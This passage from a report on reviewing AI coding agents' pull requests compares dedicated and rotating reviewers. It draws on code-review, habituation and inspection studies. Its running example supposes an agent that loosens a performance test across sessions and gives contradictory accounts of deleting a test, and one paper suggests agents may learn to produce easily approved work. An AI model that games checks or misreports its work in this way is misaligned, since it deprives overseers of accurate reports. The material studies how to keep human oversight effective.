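The studies conflict partly because they count different things as useful. In the Microsoft study, pointing out a misspelled word counts as much as preventing a crash, so reviewers who know a file can score well by making many small, accurate remarks. Questions lower a reviewer's score, and first-time reviewers have the most to ask. The OpenStack developers, however, rated questions above remarks about documentation. Some of the gap at Microsoft is therefore probably due to newcomers learning the code rather than overlooking faults.

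The Nova scores were meant to correct for trivial comments but do so only slightly. On a five-point scale, an accepted comment about documentation scored 3.63, and an accepted report of a functional defect, where the code does the wrong thing, scored 4.26. As in the Microsoft study, the score still depends far more on whether the author accepted the comment than on its subject.

The method of analysis probably matters more. Turzo and Bosu estimated the effects of 15 factors together, so familiarity with a file counted only if it made a difference beyond that of general experience. Bosu and colleagues compared people who knew a file with people who didn't, so the gap they found includes the effects of any other differences between the two groups. The Nova model explained very little of the variation in comment quality, but its results make a large effect of familiarity unlikely. Even at the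 upper end of the 95% confidence interval, ten times as many earlier reviews of a file would raise the score by less than 0.1 points, whereas a gap as large as Microsoft's would amount to more than a full point.

None of these studies counted the faults that reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer makes four comments, three of them useful, and another makes 20, eight of them useful. The first has a higher percentage of useful comments (75% against 40%), but the second has improved the code in more places. A reviewer who approves a broken change without commenting doesn't lower their percentage.

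In a second analysis, Turzo and Bosu looked at defects more directly by comparing comments about functional defects with other comments. Fewer than a fifth of the comments were about functional defects. Earlier reviews of the file again made no detectable difference, but reviewers with more coding experience in the project raised fewer false alarms.

The better evidence on missed defects comes from the 2016 study of Qt and OpenStack and a study of Mozilla by Kononenko and colleagues. According to Turzo and Bosu's summary of the Mozilla study, reviewers with more experience on the project missed fewer defects. Both studies support using reviewers who know the project or module, which is broader knowledge than having seen a particular file.

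Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect support in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*. They trained AI models to write review comments, giving more weight to examples from people who had written or reviewed more of the project. Their best model identified 129% more functional problems than a standard model that weighted all examples equally. It did best when the weights were based on experience with the same package, a group of related files, rather than the whole project. This suggests that people who know that part of the code comment more on functional problems, but it doesn't measure how many they miss.

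### Sorting faults by the knowledge they require

How much familiarity with the code helps depends on the fault. Suppose the agent in the running example is building software for a delivery company. It adds a page that divides the total delivery time by the number of deliveries, and the page crashes on any day without deliveries. The fault is visible in the change alone, so a competent reviewer who is new to the project or an AI reviewer can find it as easily as a dedicated reviewer can.

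In another session, the agent changes a function to give delivery times in minutes instead of seconds, and correctly updates every part of the repository that uses it. But another team's billing program reads the figures every night and still expects seconds, so it will charge customers a sixtieth of what they owe. Nothing in the change mentions billing. A reviewer who knows about the connection sees the problem immediately, while a newcomer has to find it in a document or think to ask who else uses the figures. The week 20 report in local time is a similar fault, because a reviewer can recognize it only by knowing about an earlier decision. A good handover can pass on both facts, since each fits in a sentence.

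Other faults show only across sessions. Suppose the project requires a page to load within 200 milliseconds, and a test enforces that limit. In week 12 the page is slightly too slow, so the agent raises the test's limit by 10%, explaining that a new feature needs the time. If it does this in eight sessions, the limit reaches 200 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 429 milliseconds, more than twice what the project requires, although no single increase looked unreasonable. An agent can also give explanations that are believable alone but contradict each other. For example, it might say in week 9 that it deleted a test because the feature no longer existed, then report in week 17 that it fixed a bug in the same feature.

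Only a dedicated reviewer has seen both explanations, and might remember the first when reading the second. A newcomer would have to search old pull requests for a contradiction they had no reason to suspect. Dedicated reviewers have less of an advantage with the loading time, because they have approved every increase and may compare each new limit only with the previous week's. A newcomer who has just read the original requirement would see that the limit is now 429 instead of 200. A dedicated reviewer can make the same comparison by rereading the requirements every few weeks.

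AI reviewers probably make the first kind of fault less important in choosing a human reviewer. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI assistance increased the number of minor problems reviewers reported, but not the number of serious ones. AI reviewers can also search an entire repository, so they should catch some faults that depend on the rest of the system. They would still miss the billing program if no file mentioned it. A human reviewer's project knowledge is therefore most valuable when it covers things that aren't in the repository.

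### When an agent has written all the code

A project written by a single agent has perfect ownership by the measures that Bird and colleagues used, because the top contributor made 100% of the changes and there are no minor contributors. But these measures are useful only because people who write most of a program usually remember how it works and why. An agent that starts each session with a few notes may have written everything and still know little more than a minor contributor.

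The people reviewing an agent's code also differ from most reviewers in these studies, because they may have learned the project entirely by reviewing. At Microsoft, Bosu and colleagues thought most people had reviewed a file before they first changed it, so experience writing and reviewing overlapped. The study of Qt and OpenStack separated the two, but 18% to 50% of the people who only reviewed a module were on the project's core team and had probably written code elsewhere in the project.

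The Nova result seems more discouraging for these reviewers, since better comments went with coding experience. However, people who had written a lot of code for the project had usually reviewed a lot too, and the two measures were so closely correlated that Turzo and Bosu kept only the coding one in their model. Their result could equally mean that people who have done many reviews in a project write better comments. A team that doesn't want to depend on that interpretation could have its dedicated reviewer fix some of the agent's faults by hand, to gain some experience of writing the code.

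Agents may also be more likely than people to act on bad comments. When a newcomer misunderstands the code and asks for an unnecessary change, a human author can explain the mistake, but an agent may just make the change. A mistaken comment that would have taken a colleague a few minutes to answer can then introduce a fault. If agents do this often, knowing the project matters more than the human studies suggest, because it helps reviewers avoid asking for the wrong thing. Defining a useful comment as one that leads to a change would also stop working, because bad comments would lead to changes too.

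The 2026 evidence on AI-written code is consistent with reviewers needing to know the project. Kamalı and colleagues name missing context as reviewers' main difficulty and cite a finding that AI-generated contributions need more rounds of review than human ones. Missing project context was also the most common complaint about AI-written changes among practitioners surveyed by Rahman, Alam and colleagues. Neither paper compares reviewers who know a project with reviewers who don't, so any estimate of the advantage is a guess based on studies of human-written code.

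Reviewers who know the author well may give less useful comments. In Nova, comments were less useful when the reviewer and author had been through more reviews together, though the effect was tiny, about 0.04 points on the five-point scale for ten times as many shared reviews. These pairs also produced more discussion, documentation remarks and false alarms relative to reports of functional defects. Turzo and Bosu attribute the drop in usefulness to reviewers learning an author's strengths and no longer looking closely at those parts of the work, and they recommend rotating reviewers where possible. A dedicated reviewer who has seen the same agent handle dates correctly for 20 weeks may stop checking them.

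## How scrutiny changes as reviewers see more agent work

When reviewers approve more of an agent's work as they see more of it, the agent may have earned their trust, or they may have stopped looking closely. For example, a reviewer who stops checking an agent's dates after 20 weeks of correct ones may be putting the time to better use, or may be about to miss an error.

### Four hundred repeat reviewers

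*Habituation at the Gate*, from June 2026, uses a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to popular open-source projects between January and July 2025. It covers the 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. They submitted 11,429 reviews in total, with a median of 17 each. In each review, the person approved the change, requested changes or only commented.

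The researchers sorted each person's reviews by date and compared the first half with the second. They also divided each person's reviews into tenths, then combined everyone's first tenths, second tenths and so on.

| Measure | First half | Second half | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | – | – | 11.2% | 5.6% |
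| Comments on specific lines, per review | – | – | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | – | – | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median hours from opening to review | 3.9 | 13.5 | – | – |

Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the other 20%. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines, and pull requests waited more than three times as long for a review.

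When about 30% of reviews approved the work, most of the others only commented on it rather than rejecting it. Comment-only reviews fell from about 61% of reviews in the first tenth to about 52% in the last tenth. Most of the rise in approvals therefore came from reviews that would earlier have ended in comments, rather than from reviews that would have requested changes.

A reviewer can also review one pull request several times, commenting on early versions and approving the last. If every pull request ended in exactly one approval, an approval rate of 30.1% would mean about 3.3 reviews per pull request, and 36.8% would mean about 2.7. The whole increase could therefore come from reviewers asking for fewer rounds of revision rather than accepting a larger share of pull requests.

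### Why the smaller figure is safer to quote

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths, but by only 6.7 points between the halves. Both figures mostly reflect the same trend. Approval averaged 29.3% across the first five tenths and 36.7% across the last five, a difference of 7.4 points. The 14.5-point figure is larger because it compares only the two ends, where an unusual batch of reviews can also distort the result more.

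The comparison of halves includes all 400 people, measures each against their own earlier reviews, and is the one the researchers tested for statistical significance. When they gave every reviewer equal weight, the result was almost the same (30.5% to 36.6%). The tenths give more weight to people who reviewed a lot, and may also cover fewer people. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a September 2026 follow-up on the same data, Yu, Liu and Zhang calculated the tenths from only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews and got nearly identical rates.

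*Habituation at the Gate* gives the same figures for requested changes, 11.2% and 5.6%, for the first and second halves as for the first and last tenths. Both are unlikely to be right, since averaging the tenths within each half gives about 8.9% for the first half and 6.7% for the second.

A team can't tell from either comparison how many sessions a reviewer can serve before approval starts to rise. The last tenth is one or two reviews for someone with 17, and 20 for someone with 200. Yu and colleagues also found that a steady rise fitted the data better than a sudden jump, so there is no obvious point at which to replace a reviewer.

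### Calendar time, size and human-written code

Approval could have risen because something changed for everybody during those months. To check this, the researchers fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from both the date and the number of reviews the person had done. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. This only weakly favors experience as the explanation, because each person's review count rises with the date, and 17 reviews are very few for separating the two effects.

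Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either; the median number of changed lines stayed flat. A shift to easier tasks could still have raised approval. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that, across 7,156 pull requests from the same dataset, projects accepted 82.1% of those for documentation but 66.1% of those for new features. However, the work of Devin and GitHub Copilot, the two agents with the most repeat reviewers, shifted toward new features over time, which should have lowered approval.

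The last control compares agents' code with people's code in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the time when reviewing agents' pull requests and 37.8% when reviewing people's. By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about 10 points higher. Yu and colleagues say the rate for people's code had no clear direction, which seems the more cautious reading of a few months' data. Either way, it did not rise, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

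A change in the mix of agents weakens this comparison. In the pull requests that Pinna and colleagues examined, Devin was the only agent before late February, and Copilot and OpenAI's Codex arrived in mid-May. The January rate may therefore reflect reactions to Devin alone, and the June rate reactions to several agents.

### Earned trust

*Habituation at the Gate* offers three explanations for the rise: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, they had too much to review, or they had become habituated. The right staffing decision depends on which explanation is correct. A team should keep a reviewer whose trust is justified, reduce the load of one who is overworked, and make some change for one who is habituated.

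The researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, though all four agents with enough reviewers to compare received updates during 2025. If the code did improve, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Reviewers had also begun by approving agents' code less often than people's, so part of the rise in approvals may be excess caution wearing off.

People may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions, which would improve the code even if the agent stayed the same. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) suggests this and gives an example from one open-source project. Early in the project's use of agents, a maintainer sent a Devin pull request back several times, partly because Devin kept editing a file it should have left alone. Much later, the same maintainer approved another of Devin's pull requests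 with little discussion after it passed 13 of 15 automated checks. The maintainer may have learned what Devin did well, or may have stopped asking about checks that didn't pass.

The same study divided each project's use of agents into four equal periods. The estimated probability of a project merging an agent's pull request was 65.4% in the first period and 67.7% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample differs from that of *Habituation at the Gate*, but the result is consistent with reviewers going through fewer rounds without accepting many more pull requests.

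Results for individual agents are hard to explain by better code alone. Pinna and colleagues found that acceptance rose steadily only for Devin, from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, and stayed flat for Copilot and Codex. Yet in *Habituation at the Gate*, approval rose most among Copilot's reviewers, by 9.1 points, compared with 3.8 for Devin's. If better code were the cause, approval should have risen more among Devin's reviewers.

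Acceptance is a poor measure of quality, though, because it depends on the reviewers. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. The checker found many signs of poor design and a smaller number of bugs, which were often severe. A rising approval rate therefore does not show that the code is getting better.

### Workload

The longer waits suggest that reviewers' queues were growing. A reviewer with a long queue may read each change faster and comment less, even if they are as alert as ever. Similarly, at the company that He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled while the share of pull requests that people commented on fell.

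But the waiting time starts when the agent opens the pull request, so it includes any hours before the reviewer looks at it. Nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading. Reviews that came after longer waits were barely more likely to end in approval, and the average correlation of 0.08 may be due to chance. Workload could explain the lack of comments without explaining much of the rise in approval.

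If workload is the cause, rotation makes the problem worse. In the running example, where 10% of project knowledge goes stale between sessions, each replacement adds 10.8 hours of learning to a team that is already short of time.

### Habituation

The researchers favor habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate hardly changed left about as many as before. The researchers argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely.

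Comment counts are weaker evidence of how closely reviewers inspect code than this argument needs. A careful reviewer finds fewer problems to mention in better code. Comment-only reviews also usually contain more comments than approvals do, so the count falls when approvals replace them, whatever the reason for the change.

Yu and colleagues scored 10,104 of the comments on the variety of their vocabulary, how unpredictable the words were, how often they referred to specific code, and whether they asked a question or proposed an action. None of the four measures declined with experience, and on each, about as many reviewers' scores rose as fell.

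Comment length did not change either, averaging 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Words per review therefore fell in the June study mostly because reviewers wrote fewer comments, not shorter ones. This makes it less likely that they had begun to leave token remarks, but we cannot tell from comment length which problems they left unmentioned, and those matter most for oversight.

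The follow-up found that reviewers' later comments differed from their own earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but the changes varied from person to person. Approval rates also tended to change before the comments became more or less specific. A manager who watches the wording of comments for early signs of habituation will probably notice them too late, if at all.

These records support the claim that people approve agents' code more readily with experience. They don't show that people miss more faults, because nobody rechecked the approved code for them.

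### Approving more and interrupting more

A reviewer who chooses better where to look can check less of an agent's work and still catch as much. Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026 provide some support for this. At that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn these requests off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions, each a single sitting with the agent, used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

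Anthropic's explanation is that people approved each action in advance when they were new, so they had little need to interrupt, but with experience they let the agent work and stepped in when something looked wrong. A dedicated reviewer of finished code could similarly skim the formatting, for example, and use the time to check whether a change affects the billing program. That reviewer would make fewer comments and might approve more quickly, but could catch more of the serious faults.

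Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is further evidence that delegating more can be sensible. An AI classifier rated how well people understood the task they had given Claude Code. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. The share of sessions with evidence of success, such as passing tests, was 15% for novices and 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. People who delegated more tended to get better results. However, the classifier based its ratings partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the ratings may reflect how well the session went.

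The interruption figures have weaknesses too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. Across all users, only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised agents differently from the start.

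Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions is therefore no better a measure of oversight than the number of comments, and a team needs to know how many faults people catch.

### Fewer catches within one sitting

A later experiment by Anthropic did measure how often reviewers caught a problem. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Once per session, it replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

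This is the most direct evidence here that people catch fewer problems as they review more, but it covers a single sitting, not months of review. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

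People seem to pay more attention to more substantial decisions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the approval rate at 93% and attributes it to "approval fatigue". A weekly review of an agent's work is closer to judging a plan than to approving one command, so a reviewer's attention may hold up better than the testers' did.

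Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. One described examining the output at first and then easing off: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said they might not notice themselves doing this when busy. In a follow-up experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily spotted faulty work that visibly failed the checks, but often missed defects the checks didn't catch, even though they felt confident.

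A team therefore can't rely on reviewers to report that their attention has slipped. An obvious failure may restore it, though the interviews don't show for how long. One interviewee said that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it". So a reviewer who has just missed a serious fault may be more careful than a replacement would be.

### Habituation to agents and to a project

A team choosing between dedicated and rotating reviewers most needs to know whether reviewers become habituated to one project or to agents in general. Bringing in a new reviewer helps with habituation to the project, but that reviewer may already be habituated to agents.

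*Habituation at the Gate* and its follow-up measure a reviewer's experience with agents by counting the agent pull requests that person has reviewed across all projects. By this measure, a replacement who spent the first 20 weeks reviewing another agent's project has as much experience in week 21 as the dedicated reviewer who left.

The shift may carry over from one agent to another, but the evidence is weak. Among people who had reviewed the work of at least two agents, approval rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. It fell by 10.3 points for Cursor's agent, though that figure comes from very few reviewers. The researchers take the rises as a sign that the change comes from the reviewer rather than from one agent's code. But the averages don't show that the same people became more approving of several agents, and only one or two cases in the data allowed a direct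 comparison.

The similarity is also weaker in the full group of 400, where the rise was 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex. Only Copilot's rise was clearly above zero. The other agents' groups were so small that their true shifts could be as large as Copilot's or close to zero.

The studies can't rule out habituation to a project either. Many of these reviewers probably maintain one project and do most of their reviewing there, so as they see more of agents' work, they also see more agent-written code in the same files. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow reviewers who moved to a new project while still reviewing agents' work, or who went back to a familiar project after a period without agents.

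Even so, moving a reviewer to another project may not restore scrutiny. In the Nova project, comments became slightly less useful as the reviewer and author did more reviews together. If the same agent works on both projects, the reviewer still has a familiar author, even though the codebase is new.

### What the rotation advice would change

*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers so that no one person does an excessive share of a team's agent reviews. It also suggests having a second person check some of the changes after a reviewer has approved many in a row, and showing reviewers their own approval trend next to data on later defects. The researchers tested none of these measures. Their rotation advice concerns a person's total exposure to agents, so moving reviewers from one agent's project to another is not enough alone to follow it.

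*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does most of the work, people have fewer chances to gather evidence, solve problems and practice their skills. Their knowledge and alertness decline, and they are then least able to step in when the agent does something unusual. This extends the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The paper adds that developers may train agents on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

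Much of their evidence comes from people who use AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, rather than from people who only review. A reviewer who used to write code and now only reads code written by an agent may well lose skill in the same way, but that is an inference. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions the person must authorize in real time. This reply is less convincing for weekly reviews, where the reviewer judges finished work before it is added to the project.

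Their proposals include enforced breaks, shifts that divide long oversight tasks between people, and rotations to a different task or to a version of the same task without AI. They also suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves. They didn't test these measures in their position paper, but the advice has the advantage of addressing loss of skill as well as habituation. A month of writing code by hand could help with both, whereas switching to reviewing another agent would give someone no practice in writing code.

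The running example shows that the form of rotation matters. Suppose four people each review a different agent's project for 40 weeks and swap projects every ten weeks. The team spends about 130 extra hours learning new projects, but each person still reviews agents' work in all 40 weeks. If the problem is habituation to agents in general, the swaps do nothing to reduce it.

Suppose two people share one project, each alternating between four weeks of reviewing and four weeks of work without agents. If 10% of project knowledge goes stale each week, about 59% (0.9⁵) of a returning reviewer's knowledge is still current, and catching up takes about 4.9 hours. Over 40 weeks, learning and reviewing take about 219 hours, compared with 179 for one dedicated reviewer and 211 for four people serving ten sessions each. This is 8 hours more than the four-person arrangement, but both reviewers get regular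 time away from agents, and the team always has a second person who knows the project.

The 219 hours don't include any output lost during the weeks without agents. That loss could be large at a company where agents write most of the code. Four weeks may also be too short to restore a reviewer's scrutiny. A team could find out by planting a few errors before and after a reviewer's break and comparing how many the reviewer catches.

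## Why new inspectors report more violations than returning ones

Restaurant, factory and plant inspectors return to the same sites, much as a dedicated reviewer returns to the same project. Their records show what happens when a new inspector takes over a site. The studies of agent code review can't show this for reviewers, because they measure a reviewer's experience across all projects.

### Restaurant inspections in Florida

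In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) analyzed 426,831 inspections of about 61,000 Florida restaurants by 358 state inspectors between 2004 and 2010. The inspectors arrived unannounced and checked 55 items, which the state classed as critical violations, risk factors or non-critical violations. On average, an inspector visited the same restaurant three or four times, about six months apart, before a new inspector took over.

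Inspectors reported an average of 9.36 violations when they were new to a restaurant and 7.38 when they had been there before, a gap of 27%. After controlling for differences between restaurants, inspectors and years, which explain some of the gap, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, depending on the type of violation.

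Nearly all of the decline happens by an inspector's second visit to a restaurant. Reported critical violations fell by 17.8% of their average number between the first and second visits, but by only 0.8% between the second and third. This timing matters for a team deciding how long a reviewer should stay.

Restaurants' repairs could explain why the violation count falls as the same inspector returns, but not why it rises again when a new inspector arrives, since the new inspector should find a cleaner restaurant. New faults that build up between visits can't explain the rise either, because they would also build up before a returning inspector's visit. Some repairs did last, since successive new inspectors found slightly fewer critical violations after Jin and Lee removed general trends, but each still found more than the inspector they replaced.

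The state might also have sent new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants. To rule this out, Jin and Lee used changes of inspector that had nothing to do with how clean a restaurant was, such as those that happen when an inspector retires or a new one is hired. They identified the areas where an inspector had left or started in the previous quarter, and estimated the effect of a new inspector using only the changes that these events predicted.

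For critical violations, this gave almost the same result as the ordinary comparison, about 0.27 extra violations per inspection. The result for risk factors was also similar (0.29 compared with 0.31), but the estimate for non-critical violations nearly tripled, from 0.39 to 1.14. New hires may be stricter about small matters in ways that the controls for inexperience missed, so the size of the effect on non-critical violations is uncertain.

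Bribery is an unlikely cause. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and a separate office set the amount, so restaurants had little to gain from winning over an inspector. A restaurant willing to bribe an inspector would also have had reason to do so on the first visit.

### Attention narrows after the first visit

Jin and Lee proposed two mechanisms, and the first concerns where inspectors look. A new inspector doesn't know where a restaurant is likely to fail, and the previous inspector's report helps little because it mostly gives a yes or no for each item. The new inspector therefore checks everything. On a second visit, the same inspector goes back to the areas that had problems and spends less time on the rest. The staff can predict this, so they concentrate on those areas too. A new fault in an area that was clean last time may then go unreported.

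Returning inspectors may be sensibly saving time, since an area that was clean six months ago is probably still clean. They may also be reluctant to contradict their own earlier reports. Jin and Lee couldn't tell which. If software reviewers are only saving time, their team can show them what has changed in the project since they last looked, but if they are reluctant to contradict themselves, the team needs someone else to look.

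Saving time this way is also riskier with software that an agent is still writing. A restaurant's kitchen changes little between inspections, but an agent may have rewritten code that the reviewer found sound ten weeks earlier.

### Restaurants prepare for the inspector they know

The second mechanism is that restaurants adapt to the inspector they expect. If an inspector is strict about bathrooms and lenient about food temperatures, a restaurant that expects this inspector to return will put its effort into the bathrooms. A new inspector who cares more about food temperatures will then find that the refrigerator is too warm.

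Jin and Lee separated the two mechanisms by using how strict each inspector was at all the restaurants they visited. In simplified form, their model for each type of violation is

log(expected violations) = aN + s + b(s − p) + other factors.

N is 1 if the inspector is new to the restaurant and 0 otherwise, s is the current inspector's usual strictness, and p is the previous inspector's. The number a measures the extra attention of a first visit, which doesn't depend on who came before. The number b measures tailoring. If a restaurant has prepared for a lenient inspector and a strict one arrives, the strict inspector should find more violations than usual, so b should be positive. When the same inspector returns, s equals p and the tailoring term is zero.

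The estimated effect of attention was large. New inspectors reported 17.5% more critical violations, 14.6% more risk factors and 12.7% more non-critical violations than inspectors on a second visit. The effect of tailoring was small. A new inspector who was usually 65% stricter than the previous one found only 1.9% more critical violations than that strictness alone would predict. Jin and Lee found no effect for risk factors and a slightly negative estimate for non-critical violations, possibly because restaurants short of staff neglected minor matters to deal with critical ones.

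Nobody watched the inspectors at work, so "attention" here means whatever difference remains after the model accounts for everything else. The model measures strictness by broad type of violation, so tailoring to a single item, such as bathrooms, could be counted as a change in attention. Jin and Lee checked this by repeating the analysis on four common items and found that new inspectors still reported 3.8% to 16.7% more violations. They concluded that little of the attention effect was due to tailoring. However, the 3.8% was for clean food-contact surfaces, which belong to a category with an overall figure of 12.7%, so tailoring may matter more for some items than for others.

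### Changing inspectors or agreeing on standards

Jin and Lee then simulated two policies. In the first, the state assigned inspectors at random within each district, which raised the share of inspections that were first visits from 27% to more than 80%. In the second, inspectors kept their usual restaurants but all applied the same standard, either the average inspector's or the strictest inspector's.

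| Violations reported per inspection | Actual assignments | Random assignment | All as strict as the average | All as strict as the strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1.62 | 1.90 | 1.49 | 5.02 |
| Risk factor | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 8.81 |
| Non-critical | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.50 | 9.38 |

In the simulation, random assignment raised the number of reported violations by 11% to 18%, mostly because inspectors pay more attention on first visits. Making everyone as strict as the strictest inspector raised it by 12 to 17 times as much. But the strictest of 358 inspectors is an extreme standard, and may report things that others reasonably let pass. The simulation also leaves out the cost of training and travel, and assumes that restaurants wouldn't become cleaner in response.

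Even so, differences between inspectors were much larger than the difference between one inspector's first and second visits. A software team may therefore gain more by agreeing on what every reviewer must check than by changing reviewers. For example, the team could agree that every reviewer must regularly compare the page's loading time with the original requirement.

### General experience and familiarity with one site

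Ten years of reviewing code gives a reviewer general experience, while reviewing the same project 20 times gives site-specific experience. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) measured the two separately and found opposite effects. The study covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One auditing company conducted them all, checking whether suppliers to large brands followed rules on matters such as child labor, working hours and fire exits.

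Audits yielded 4% fewer violations when at least one member of the team had audited the factory before, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. Factories also improved over time. The second audit yielded 0.9 fewer violations than the first, and the third yielded 2.2 fewer than the first. But the researchers controlled for the number of earlier audits, so this general improvement doesn't account for the 4% difference. The company assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it less likely that it sent returning auditors to better factories.

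The effect may be smaller than in Florida partly because a team with one returning member could include people who had never seen the factory. The study measured only whether anyone on the team had been there before, so it can't show whether the decline came after one visit or built up over several.

General experience had the opposite effect. Teams reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked at the company, although each additional year added less than the one before. By the study's estimates, a team whose longest-serving member had been there five years reported roughly 20% more than one whose longest-serving member had been there one year. Each additional course in auditing skills added about 2%, but a graduate degree made no detectable difference. Interviews with managers suggested that auditors learn techniques through experience, such as how to detect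 child labor when no children are present that day.

Short and colleagues also found that audits yielded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for them instead of the buyer. That is twice the effect of familiarity, and it suggests that even a new reviewer may have a conflict of interest.

General experience doesn't always lead to more reported violations. In Florida, inspectors who had made 30 or fewer inspections reported 18% to 27% more violations than others, perhaps because their training was fresh or because they cited every small breach. Experienced inspectors may ignore minor breaches on purpose. Both studies, however, found that inspectors reported fewer violations when they returned to a place they had inspected before. A team can avoid this effect and still have an experienced reviewer by choosing someone who is new to the project but has reviewed many others.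 Long experience with agents' code may also make reviewers approve it more readily, as *Habituation at the Gate* found.

### Checking inspections against later recalls

Counts of reported violations can't show whether a returning inspector missed something. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) avoided this problem by using seven years of records on both US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants and later product recalls.

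A good inspection result predicted fewer recalls, but less reliably as the same investigator made more visits to a plant. The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the inspection result. Compared with an investigator's first visit, it was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third.

The study's online appendix covers 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls. Plants with a clean result had about a 27% lower recall risk than plants facing official action, and each further visit by the same investigator removed roughly half of that difference. Only 171 inspections were third visits, so the 57% figure is less certain than the 21% figure. An investigator's experience at other plants had no detectable link with recalls.

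Returning investigators were about as likely as new ones to recommend official action, the most serious outcome. A manager who tracked only that rate would have seen nothing wrong, even though the returning investigators' reports were becoming less informative. Similarly, a dedicated code reviewer might keep requesting changes at the usual rate while missing more of the faults that matter.

Recall risk also varied with the order of visits. Each repeat visit that directly followed another by the same investigator was associated with a risk about 22% higher, while each return after someone else had inspected the plant was associated with a risk about 40% lower. Only 423 visits were of the second kind, but the result suggests that the harm may come from consecutive visits by the same investigator rather than from knowledge of the plant. A former reviewer who returns after a colleague's term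 might therefore bring useful knowledge without the usual loss of scrutiny.

The recall figures don't show whether investigators overlooked more or plants became careless. Siemsen suggested in Today's Medical Developments that familiarity may allow a plant "to relax its standards". Neither recent recalls nor earlier inspection results predicted who the FDA would send back, which suggests it wasn't returning the same people to the riskiest plants. Plants making devices that needed the strictest approval did get more repeat visits, but the researchers controlled for this.

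Recalls are a better test than violation counts, but they are still imperfect because the company itself usually has to notice the fault and be willing to act on it. According to *New study reveals medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (DOTmed, 2017), rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, though this figure is projected from past records rather than measured in a trial.

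### Inspectors have less to learn than code reviewers

In Florida, a new inspector could start work at once because the same 55 items applied to every restaurant. An inspector can tell that a refrigerator is too warm without knowing what the owner decided in the past. Code reviewers can also find some faults without knowing a project's history, such as a page that crashes on a day without deliveries, but they need that history to notice that a change of units breaks the billing program.

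The inspection studies are therefore mainly evidence about faults that a newcomer can recognize without knowing the project. They don't show that new reviewers would find more of the faults that require project knowledge, and the study of Qt and OpenStack suggests that people who know little about a module let more defects through. A replacement reviewer may catch more of the faults that are recognizable without project knowledge but miss more of the rest, so the total caught could rise or fall.

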